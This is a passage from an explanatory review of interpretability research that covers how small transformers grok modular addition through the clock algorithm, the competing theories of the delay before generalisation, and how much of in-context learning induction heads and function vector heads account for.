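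Weight decay helped more than anything else the researchers tried, more than halving the number of examples the networks needed to generalize compared with most other settings. It shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if the gradient of the loss keeps offsetting the shrinkage. But the million-step run used no weight decay, so any theory of grokking has to allow for grokking without it.

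*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a late improvement grokking only if the network fits its training data, then does badly on test data for a long time before finding a solution that generalises.

### Adding numbers by adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, investigated what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to add two numbers modulo 113. Each training step used the same 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs, and after about 10,000 steps its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100 per cent.

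The trained network adds numbers by turning them into angles, a method now known as the "clock" algorithm. On a clock face with 12 hours, each hour is 30°, so 8 is 240° and 6 is 180°. Their sum is 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, or 2 on the clock. The method needs no separate step to subtract 12, because angles repeat every 360°.

A transformer has no built-in operation for adding angles, so the network works with their cosines and sines, which are the coordinates of points on a circle. It gives the number *a* the angle *wa*, where *w* is 2π*k*/113 and the whole number *k* is a frequency. The frequency is the number of times that the numbers from 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. The calculation has three steps:

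1. The embedding, which turns each symbol into a list of numbers, supplies cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
2. The attention heads and the MLP layer combine these using two school trigonometry formulas: cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. The output step gives each possible answer *c* a score proportional to cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), which it gets from cos(*w*(*a*+*b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*))sin(*wc*).

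The cosine of an angle is largest when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest score. On the clock face, the right answer, 2, scores 1, its neighbour 3 scores 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency leaves the best candidates almost tied. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network adds up the cosines for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which separates the candidates because wrong answers that score well at one frequency score badly at others. With equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 would score about 1.4.

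Some networks average the two points on the circle instead of adding the angles, a variant nicknamed "pizza". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats this as another version of the same abstract algorithm.

### Checking the algorithm against the network

Nanda and colleagues found the algorithm by breaking the network's weights and activations into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were prominent in the embedding, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five. The output step relied almost entirely on ten directions in the MLP layer's activations, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The predicted waves in *a*+*b* accounted for 93 to 98 per cent of the variation in activations along these directions, which confirms an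 intermediate step of the algorithm as well as its output.

The ablation results support this explanation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Removing the ten directions from the MLP layer's activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.7 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability. When the researchers replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using a single frequency, the loss rose by only 3 per cent.

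This is much stronger evidence than interpretability researchers usually have. It covers the weights, the intermediate values and the answers, and the task is small enough to test on every pair. The algorithm still doesn't match the network exactly. The five cosines account for 95 per cent of the variation in the scores, and 79 neurons do not closely follow a single frequency. When the researchers kept only the five frequencies in the scores, the loss fell by 70 per cent, so the network also computes something that slightly interferes with its own answers. The algorithm explains why the network succeeds but not this interference.

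Other networks used different frequencies, such as 14, 15 and 26 in one trained on 70 per cent of the pairs. But every network that generalised with weight decay used some version of the algorithm.

### The circuit grows before accuracy jumps

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in copies of the network from earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, which are quantities that change gradually before a sudden change in behaviour. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output scores. It is low if the angle-adding circuit already works. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when only those five frequencies are removed. It is low if the network can still answer from memory.

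| Phase | Steps | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Stays high | Falls | Falls on training pairs, stays high on test pairs |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Flat on both |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly on test pairs |

For 8,000 steps, the network gradually replaced memorised answers with calculated ones, while its ordinary training and test losses hardly changed. Test accuracy jumped only when the memorised part was shrinking, presumably because that part had been adding wrong scores on pairs the network had never seen.

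These measures could not have predicted the jump, because they depend on the five frequencies, which the researchers learned from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues accept that they cannot predict when a network will grok. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers usually derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier copies of the network. Howe's forecasts of copying, by contrast, used a rule he had fixed before training the new models.

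### What the algorithm leaves unexplained

A network can learn to add angles without grokking. When Nanda and colleagues trained networks on 60 per cent or more of the pairs, the networks generalised at once and ended up using the same algorithm as networks that grok. The algorithm therefore cannot cause the delay in generalisation seen in grokking.

The record of the three phases does not explain it either. It does not show why memorising came first, why the network kept changing when its training loss was already close to zero, or why this took about 10,000 steps rather than 500 or a million. These are all forms of the training question, and researchers have tried to answer them with theories about how training works.

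### Circuit efficiency

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) starts from two opposing pressures on a network's weights. Once a network gets every training example right, it can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, which usually requires larger weights. Weight decay shrinks the weights. Together, these pressures favour more *efficient* circuits, which produce large scores from small weights.

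On this theory, grokking requires that a network can learn both a memorising circuit and a generalising one, and that the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. The network then learns the memorising circuit first, and training gradually shifts weight to the generalising one. Varma and colleagues built a simple simulation that met these conditions, and it reproduced the typical delay in generalisation. The delay vanished when they made both circuits equally fast to learn, and the simulation never generalised when they made the generalising circuit less efficient.

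The generalising circuit should be more efficient only when there is enough training data, because memorising another example takes extra weight, whereas a circuit that can add already handles it. At some critical amount of data, the two circuits should be equally efficient. Varma and colleagues used this to predict an effect they called *ungrokking*, which they believed nobody had reported. If a network that has grokked continues to train on fewer examples than the critical number, it should go back to memorising.

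They trained networks on all the pairs modulo 113, then continued training on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy collapsed to nearly zero. They had also predicted that the strength of weight decay would not affect the final accuracy, since it penalises both circuits in the same way. The curves for different strengths almost coincided. They then trained 200 new networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the critical number. At least six of these clearly settled at middling test accuracy, as expected if the two circuits were evenly matched.

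Ungrokking is the best evidence for this theory, because the researchers predicted this surprising result before they looked for it. An earlier result seems to conflict with the theory. Nanda and colleagues found that networks trained on addition modulo 53 never generalised at the weight decay the team usually used, but did at five times that strength. This is consistent with the theory only if the networks with weaker decay needed more training than they were given.

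Ayonrinde and Jaburi objected that efficiency in this theory is only hypothesised, but Varma and colleagues measured it by comparing the size of a network's scores with the size of its weights. They confirmed that memorising becomes less efficient with more data and that generalising does not. However, they measured the two in separate networks and assumed that each network contained only one kind of circuit.

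The theory also has two gaps, which Varma and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that the generalising circuit is slower to learn, and it relies on weight decay, although grokking can happen without weight decay.

### From fixed features to learned ones

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offer a reason why memorising comes first. A network starts with random weights, and therefore random features. It can often fit its training data by changing each weight very slightly, which leaves the features almost unchanged and alters only how the network combines them. Theorists call this *lazy* training. In *rich* training, the features change to suit the task.

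In the lazy regime, the network's output is approximately

*f*(*w*, *x*) ≈ *f*(*w*<sub>0</sub>, *x*) + ∇*f*(*w*<sub>0</sub>, *x*) · (*w* − *w*<sub>0</sub>),

where *x* is the input, *w*<sub>0</sub> the starting weights and *w* the current ones. The gradient ∇*f* measures how the output responds to each weight, and it stays at its starting value. Random features can be good enough to fit a limited training set and still be useless for new examples. Kumar and colleagues propose that a network groks when it fits the data lazily and only later learns better features. This requires starting features that suit the task badly, and enough data to generalise eventually but not so much that the network generalises from the start.

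They first studied a regression problem simple enough to analyse mathematically, in which the right answer depended on the square of the input along one direction. Early in training, the network used linear terms, which reduced the training error but raised the test error. The test error fell later, when the weights lined up with that direction.

The theory also suggests that scaling a network's output can control the delay. Multiplying the output by a large number makes training lazier, because smaller changes to the weights are then enough to fit the data. By changing only this scale, Kumar and colleagues could lengthen or eliminate the delay in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied.

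In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues trained a small network to add modulo 23 without weight decay, and it grokked while its weights grew. This is a counterexample to the idea that grokking always comes from weights shrinking, but it doesn't contradict Varma and colleagues' results in networks with weight decay. Kumar and colleagues do not predict how long the delay will be, and their theory does not explain why the learned features should be waves.

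### Why the features are waves

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) address this in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*. A network's *margin* is the smallest gap, across all examples, between its score for the right answer and its score for the highest-scoring wrong one. Enlarging all the weights can widen this gap, so a fair comparison holds the total size of the weights fixed. An earlier theorem shows that the best solutions under a very weak penalty on weight size approach the largest possible margin.

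Morwani and colleagues worked out the form of the largest-margin solutions for modular addition in networks with one hidden layer, where each neuron squares its input. They proved that if the layer is wide enough, every neuron in a largest-margin solution uses a single frequency, and every possible frequency appears in at least one neuron. Other solutions also answer every pair correctly without relying on a few frequencies, but their margins are smaller. When the researchers trained such networks, the weights matched the prediction.

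This is the most precise answer so far to why training produced this mechanism rather than another, but it applies to a simplified network. For addition modulo 113, the theorem requires all 56 frequencies, while the transformer used five. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a trainable embedding or more layers sharply reduces the number of frequencies a network learns. The theorem also assumes that the network trains on every pair, which leaves no unseen pairs on which to generalise late, so it identifies where training should end up but doesn't explain the delay.

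Margin maximisation fits well with circuit efficiency, since both rank solutions by the difference in scores each produces with a given amount of weight.

### Rounding errors

Networks that grok with weight decay often fail to generalise at all without it. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced many of these failures to rounding in computer arithmetic. The softmax, the final step that converts scores into probabilities, raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven digits, so adding anything much smaller than one ten-millionth to 1 gives exactly 1. Once the right answer's score is far enough ahead, the computer rounds its probability to 1 and the loss to 0. The training signal for the right answer then disappears, and learning stalls. Prieto and colleagues call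 this *softmax collapse*.

A network reaches this point because, once it gets every training example right, it can lower its loss just by scaling up all its scores, which makes it more confident without changing any of its answers. Prieto and colleagues found that training updates after memorisation mostly scale up the scores in this way, and they argue that this is also why generalisation takes so long.

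They tested the two claims separately. Without weight decay, a network trained on 40 per cent of the pairs modulo 113 stayed at chance on the others. When they replaced the softmax with a function that grows linearly instead of exponentially, the same network grokked while its weights grew. Next, they restored the ordinary softmax and removed the part of each update that only rescales the weights. Networks then generalised without the long delay, and a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100 per cent test accuracy within 400 steps.

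Replacing the softmax changes the training signals as well as the rounding. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) tests the effect of rounding more cleanly by keeping the same mathematical function and rewriting the code so that it no longer rounds the small terms away. On a task without weight decay, the standard code reached 61 per cent test accuracy and then fell to 23 per cent when the rounding began, while the corrected code went on to reach 85 per cent. On another task, with weight decay, all five networks grokked faster with the corrected code.

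Rounding errors can therefore prevent or slow generalisation, but they are not the whole cause of the delay, since networks still grok when the arithmetic is accurate. The correction also removed the "slingshots", repeated spikes in the loss that, according to an earlier theory, caused grokking.

### Grokking without weight decay

Published results on grokking without weight decay seem to contradict one another, but the experiments differed in several ways:

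| Study | Task and network | Share of pairs in training | Result without weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues | Division modulo 97, two-layer transformer | 50% | Groks after nearly a million steps |
| Nanda and colleagues | Addition modulo 113, one-layer transformer | 30% | Does not grok |
| Kumar and colleagues | Addition modulo 23, one hidden layer, squared-error loss | 90% | Groks while the weights grow |
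| Prieto and colleagues | Addition modulo 113, two hidden layers | 40% | Does not grok with the ordinary softmax, does with the replacement |

Prieto and colleagues can explain most of this pattern. A network with less data memorises it more easily, so softmax collapse comes earlier, sometimes before the network has made any progress on the test pairs. Barron and colleagues report that Nanda and colleagues calculated the loss in 64-bit arithmetic. The extra precision only postpones the collapse. Squared-error loss avoids the problem because it penalises scores that overshoot their target, which stops them from growing indefinitely. That explains the result modulo 23, although Prieto and colleagues report that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise in the same conditions.

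Weight decay is therefore not necessary for grokking, so any theory that depends on it is incomplete. Varma and colleagues suggest that ordinary training has a weaker built-in tendency towards efficient solutions, which would explain why grokking still happens without weight decay, but more slowly. This is plausible because theorists have proved that training moves some networks towards larger margins even without a penalty on their weights. But the experiments by Varma and colleagues did not test this addition to the theory.

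Researchers disagree mainly about what weight decay does when it is present. Varma and colleagues argue that it selects the more efficient circuit. Prieto and colleagues argue that it mainly stops the scores from growing out of control. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it may push the network out of lazy training. All three effects could occur at once, and none of the theories explains every result. Runaway scores do not obviously explain why a network would ungrok on a smaller dataset, and efficiency under weight decay cannot explain why a network groks without weight decay.

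The experiments do not settle which effect matters most, because more data, a smaller output scale, and updates that cannot rescale the weights are each enough to prevent grokking. The absence of any one of them is not necessarily the cause in every network that groks. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal link between weight size and delayed generalisation as unclear. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) makes the more general point that similar learning curves can have different causes.

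### How long the delay lasts

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) identifies the length of the delay as the main question that earlier work left open. The clearest answers come from models much simpler than a transformer. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) studied ridge regression, which fits a linear formula while penalising large coefficients. It proved that ridge regression can fit its training data early, predict badly on new data for a long time and eventually become as accurate as one likes. It also derived bounds on the delay from the training settings and showed that changing those settings can lengthen or remove the delay. In experiments, the bounds described the behaviour of some non-linear networks too.

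*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a similar process in neural networks, in which a fast phase ends at the lazy solution and a slow drift towards the rich one follows. This supports Kumar and colleagues' account and suggests that weight decay helps trigger or speed up the second phase.

A linear formula has no attention heads or circuit for adding angles. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves. At least some of the delay must therefore come from general properties of fitting data, which researchers could not discover by studying one network's circuit. A formula for the delay, however, would not explain how the network adds.

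### Beyond small arithmetic tasks

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking in networks that worked with images, language and molecules, so the effect is not limited to arithmetic. But they had to induce it, which for images of handwritten digits meant starting with unusually large weights. According to Kumar and colleagues, this makes training lazy.

Large language models also differ in their data supply from networks trained on small arithmetic tasks, which see the same few thousand examples thousands of times and so have the opportunity and time to memorise them. Nanda and colleagues tried three other tasks with an almost unlimited supply of new examples. Training and test loss fell together, and no network grokked. When they limited the training data to between 512 and 700 examples, the networks grokked on all three tasks.

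Even with unlimited data, a network learning to continue repeated sequences still improved abruptly, and a network adding five-digit numbers learned the digits of the answer in separate bursts. An ability can therefore appear suddenly in a language model without the model memorising first, and the theories of grokking would not explain this. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) proposes monitoring the change from memorisation to generalisation in language models without a test set, but that change is harder to identify when most of the text is new to the model.

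Varma and colleagues expect efficiency and speed of learning to matter in large models too, but they do not expect the same sharp jump. Modular addition has only two solutions, an inefficient one that is learned quickly and an efficient one that is learned slowly. Predicting text draws on spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and the circuits for these probably vary widely in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned. The method that revealed the angle-adding algorithm is also hard to extend, because it took a great deal of manual work on one small network and depended on the researchers recognising waves in a task whose mathematics they already understood.

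## How much of a behaviour a known circuit accounts for: induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and the latest token is A, the head raises the score of B. Researchers know in detail how small networks do this, and have also found induction heads in large language models. In 2022 a team at the AI company Anthropic proposed that these heads might explain most of *in-context learning*, the ability to use information in the prompt to improve predictions without changing the weights. Later estimates have ranged from nearly all of it to almost none, depending on what researchers measured and which heads they removed.

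### How the circuit works

An attention head compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each earlier position, and attends most to the positions where the two match. On the sequence A B … A, the induction circuit works in three steps:

1. At the position of B, a *previous-token head* attends one position back and adds a record to the running sum that the preceding token was A.
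2. At the second A, an induction head in a later layer uses A as its query. Its keys come from those records, so the match is at the position of B.
3. The induction head copies B from there to the current position, which raises the score of B as the next token.

For example, the name "Dursleys" appears repeatedly in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. The tokenizer splits it into several tokens, the last of which is "leys". Once the name has appeared in the text, the circuit can predict "leys" from the token before it, even if the name was never in the training data.

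The circuit needs two layers because the running sum at B's position starts with no information about the token before it. A head in an earlier layer has to add that information before the induction head can use it, because heads in the same layer all work from the same sum and can't use each other's output. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this explanation by building one-layer models in which each key could include part of the previous token's key. These models didn't need a previous-token head, and they developed in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack.

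The same team saw signs of another version of the circuit in GPT-2. In this version, the earlier head attends from the second A to the first and copies the first A's position. The induction head then attends to the next position, which holds B. This version also needs two layers.

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where familiar word associations cannot help. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one in the first copy, and it must raise that token's score. Many later experiments check only the attention. For example, *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) repeats a sequence of 1,000 common tokens and rates a head by the average attention it gives, from each token in the second copy, to the token that followed it in the first.

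### The case for a general mechanism

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. They measured in-context learning as the gap between a model's loss on the 50th token of a text and its loss on the 500th. Later tokens are easier to predict because more text comes before them, so a wider gap suggests the model uses that text better.

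In models with more than one layer, the gap stayed below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens into training. It reached about 0.4 by 5 billion tokens and hardly changed after that. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed during the same period, when there was also a bump in the training loss. The models' predictions changed as one would expect if they had started copying. They became better at predicting repeated phrases but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

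The team made six arguments that induction heads cause most in-context learning, and graded each one:

| Argument | Small models without MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form just as in-context learning improves | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both together | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | No ablations |
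| Some induction heads also perform more abstract tasks | No grade | Plausibility |
| The known mechanism could extend to abstract patterns | Weak, mechanistic | No grade |
| Small and large models give similar measurements | No grade | Analogy |

In small models without MLP layers, ablation showed that almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. For small models with MLP layers, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the causal evidence that these heads account for most in-context learning as medium, because in-context learning there could also depend on interactions between attention and MLP layers. It also rates the evidence for large models as medium, but that evidence is correlational.

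The more abstract heads came from the 13-billion-parameter model. One, given the same sentence in English, French and German, attended to the word in an earlier version that meant the same as the next word. Another worked on lists such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depended on whether the line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It gave about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier examples of the right combination. Both heads also copied random tokens. Olsson and colleagues therefore suggested that induction heads in large models can match items that are similar rather than identical, and complete a pattern by analogy.

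They also described a serious alternative, which is that the sudden change might be the point at which a model first learns to combine heads in different layers. Induction heads would then form at the same time as other mechanisms that depend on such combinations, and the timing could not show which of them improved the predictions. The argument from timing is also weaker for large models, because the team had only about 15 saved copies of each.

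### Two measures of in-context learning

Most researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains a few worked examples of a task. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo". Olsson and colleagues chose the gap in loss instead because it did not depend on which tasks they picked.

An exact copying circuit helps much more with lowering the loss on later tokens than with answering the capitals prompt. That prompt ends in a colon, and the earlier colons were followed by "Athens" and "Beijing", so copying what followed them would give a wrong answer. But repetition is common in ordinary text. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) found that 31.7 per cent of the tokens in its training data completed a pair of tokens already seen in the same stretch of text. A circuit that predicts many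 of these can lower the loss on later tokens considerably.

Few-shot learning generally improves with model size, but Olsson and colleagues found roughly the same gap in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. The large models gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. The gap is measured from the 50th token, so it excludes most of that advantage.

Subtracting one loss from another can also hide damage. Suppose removing some heads raises the loss by 0.3 at both the 50th and the 500th token. The model now predicts text less accurately, but the difference between the two losses is unchanged, so by this measure the heads contribute nothing.

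Prompts can also be designed so that different strategies give different answers. In *From Copying to Composition* (2026), a model gives one answer if it copies a similar example and another if it applies the rules in the prompt. The paper tracks how the model's choice between copying and applying the rules changes during training. A few-shot score alone does not distinguish the two strategies, because copying sometimes gives the right answer.

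### Presence, necessity, sufficiency and share

Induction heads are fairly easy to detect. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examined eight small open models, and the best head in each scored between 0.87 and 0.98 for attention to the right token, against about 0.01 for chance. However, a high attention score does not guarantee that a head copies. In one model trained by Şahin and colleagues, six of the ten heads with the highest attention scores lowered the score of the correct token.

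Induction heads are *necessary* for a behaviour if it fails without them, and *sufficient* if they can produce it when the alternatives are switched off. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) showed how much necessity and sufficiency can differ. They trained a small two-layer transformer without MLP layers on images of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained two labelled characters and a third that matched one of them, and the network had to give the third character's label. The labels changed from prompt to prompt, so the network could not memorise them.

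All eight heads in the second layer developed some induction behaviour. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by only about 1 per cent, because the others could make up for it. Yet the strongest head was almost sufficient by itself. With the other seven switched off, accuracy was still 98 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing between the two labels.

This makes it hard to define what share of a behaviour a head accounts for. Removing the strongest head barely reduces the network's success, yet that head alone can achieve almost all of it. A percentage is meaningful only if researchers specify the behaviour, the score that counts as zero, and how they divide the credit among heads that can do the same job.

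In *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the best induction head damaged copying significantly more than removing random heads in three language models, but the effect was weak or unclear in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP layer at the same depth often did as much damage or more. In Pythia-70m, removing that layer lowered the copying score by 2.16, compared with 1.41 for the head. *Reading Without a Reader* therefore claims only that induction circuits play a causal role.

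Removing whole groups of heads gives larger effects. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used the weights of GPT-2 small to estimate how strongly each head's output could influence every later head, and sorted the heads into groups. Removing one group, which included all five known induction heads, destroyed 94.7 per cent of the model's ability to copy from the prompt. This loss can't be attributed to the five heads alone, because the group contained others, including two of the name movers that help the model identify indirect objects.

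Induction heads may also be necessary in one model and not in another. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment on artificial sequences. With every induction head removed, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted no better than chance. A model with 3 billion parameters became much worse but still beat chance, so it must have had some other way to predict part of the sequence. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference in any of the models.

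### Induction heads in few-shot tasks

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested few-shot learning directly in two much larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. One task was to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair of letters, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they were random. Llama-3-8B got 91.3 per cent right after ten examples. The researchers then ablated either the heads with the highest induction scores or random heads from the same layers:

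| Heads removed from Llama-3-8B | Accuracy with induction heads removed | Accuracy with random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59.7% | 85.9% |
| 3% | 51.5% | 79.7% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy, so removing about 30 of the model's 1,024 heads destroyed almost all of this ability. In a second test, the researchers left the heads in place and only stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. Accuracy fell to 65.3 per cent when they did this to 1 per cent of heads, and to 58.7 per cent when they did it to 3 per cent. Most of the damage therefore came from losing the induction pattern.

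The effect extended beyond exact repetition. In another task, the model had to tell pairs such as "grape shark" (a fruit and an animal) from pairs such as "couch soldier" (a piece of furniture and a profession), and the examples never shared a word with the question. After five examples, removing the top 1 per cent of induction heads lowered accuracy from 83.1 to 72.1 per cent, while removing random heads lowered it to 82.1. On ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. When the task was to judge whether a sentence was subjective, removing the top 1 per cent of induction heads reduced this improvement by 63.8 per cent, compared with 11.8 per cent for random heads.

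These are good reasons to think that induction heads matter for few-shot learning in large models. But Crosbie and Shutova point out that disabling one mechanism cannot show that it is the only one.

### Function vector heads

Research on *function vectors* led to a rival explanation for few-shot learning. A function vector is a list of numbers that represents a task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding it to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without any useful examples. The attention heads that supply this information are called *function vector heads*.

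Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function vector heads, they recorded each head's average output over many prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompts no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced the head's output with its recorded average. They scored each head by how much this replacement raised the probability of the right answer. Adding the combined outputs of the top-scoring 2 per cent of heads restored most of the lost accuracy in most models, which is evidence that these heads supply sufficient information about the task.

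Induction heads and function vector heads are mostly distinct. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2 per cent for both scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But the scores are related. Function vector heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so removing the top 10 per cent of heads by induction score also removes many function vector heads.

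Yin and Steinhardt dealt with this by removing up to 20 per cent of heads by induction score while sparing the top 2 per cent of function vector heads, and then doing the reverse. They tested few-shot accuracy on 19 language tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still lowered it a great deal. The difference grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds of head had similar effects.

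However, in models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens more than removing function vector heads did. Induction heads can therefore explain much of this gap, which is what Olsson and colleagues measured, without explaining much of few-shot accuracy.

Sparing the function vector heads still does not establish how much of the behaviour induction accounts for. If a head does both jobs, an ordinary ablation includes its whole effect in induction's share, while an ablation that spares it includes none. Yin and Steinhardt measured the contribution of induction heads that are not also function vector heads, which could be smaller than the contribution of all induction heads.

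Crosbie and Shutova removed as few as 1 per cent of heads, and the overlap among top-scoring heads is usually small, so shared heads may explain only part of the large effects they found. Their tasks probably mattered too. The answer to a "Foo" or "Bar" question is always in the prompt, where an induction head can copy it, whereas many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks require a word that is not there. These results are consistent with induction heads being essential for finding a label in the prompt and nearly irrelevant for naming a capital.

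Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the comparison on three models based on the same 3-billion-parameter design and trained on the same text in the same order. One was an ordinary transformer, one started small and grew by duplicating its own layers, and one passed its activations through the same block of layers twice. In all three, function vector heads again mattered more for few-shot performance and induction heads mattered more for the gap in loss. But the grown and looped models depended on induction heads more than the ordinary one did, so the share of behaviour that induction heads account for varies with architecture even when the training text is the same.

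The same experiment includes a real case in which subtraction hid damage. When Kapl and colleagues removed 9 per cent of heads, the harm from losing induction heads grew with position in the text, while the harm from losing function vector heads soon levelled off. In the ordinary model, function vector heads remained more important than induction heads for predicting later tokens. But removing them affected the gap between the two positions less, because the harm was similar at both and largely cancelled out.

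How much of a behaviour induction heads account for also depends on how broadly one defines them. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a few-shot mechanism that includes heads which are "in effect, induction heads keyed on a class", because they match examples of the same class instead of identical tokens. About two dozen other heads work against whichever label the model saw most recently. The standard test uses random tokens, which do not belong to meaningful classes, so it could miss a head that matches only by class. Counting such heads as induction heads would raise the share of the behaviour attributed to induction, but would make the claim less specific than the original one about copying B after A.

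### A step towards later heads

Even if induction heads do little for few-shot learning in a finished model, the model may have needed them to develop function vector heads, which do more. Yin and Steinhardt found some evidence for this in seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many function vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. Few-shot accuracy also began to improve around the time induction heads appeared, long before function vector heads did.

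Yin and Steinhardt suggest that models learn induction first because it is simple, and that some heads then switch to a more effective mechanism. They also consider that these heads may combine induction with something else, and that their induction scores fall only because they divide their attention between the two. This second explanation fits less well with the damage caused by removing function vector heads that have low induction scores. The first explanation is also incomplete, because some function vector heads never had high induction scores.

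How induction heads develop is better understood, at least in small networks. Throughout training, Singh and colleagues held some of a network's activations at the values a working circuit would produce, so the network had to learn only the rest. They identified three parts the circuit needs: passing on the previous token, matching the query to the right key, and copying the label. When they supplied everything except copying, copying improved smoothly. Matching did much the same when they supplied the other two parts.

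The jump occurs because each part has little effect on the loss until the others are working. As a simplified example, suppose performance is the product of three strengths, each starting at 0.1. Doubling one of them raises performance only from 0.001 to 0.002. If the other two are already at 1, the same change raises it from 0.1 to 0.2. Singh and colleagues also found that adding more kinds of character delayed matching, while adding more labels delayed copying. These findings partly answer the training question by explaining why induction heads form suddenly and why their timing depends on the data.

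To test whether few-shot learning depends on this sudden change, researchers have to interfere with it during training. Şahin and colleagues did so with a method they call HAPAX, after the term for a word that occurs only once in a text. They trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same text, but for one they left out the loss on every token that completed an already repeated pair. These tokens stayed in the model's input, but it was not trained to predict them.

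They then tested both models on 34 tasks that do not require copying, such as naming capitals and translating words. For some tasks the right answer could still turn up among the examples by chance, so they also ran a version that excluded it:

| Measure | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at repeating random tokens, after 5,000 steps | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads that ever scored above 80% for induction attention | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
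| Few-shot accuracy | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Few-shot accuracy with the answer excluded from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

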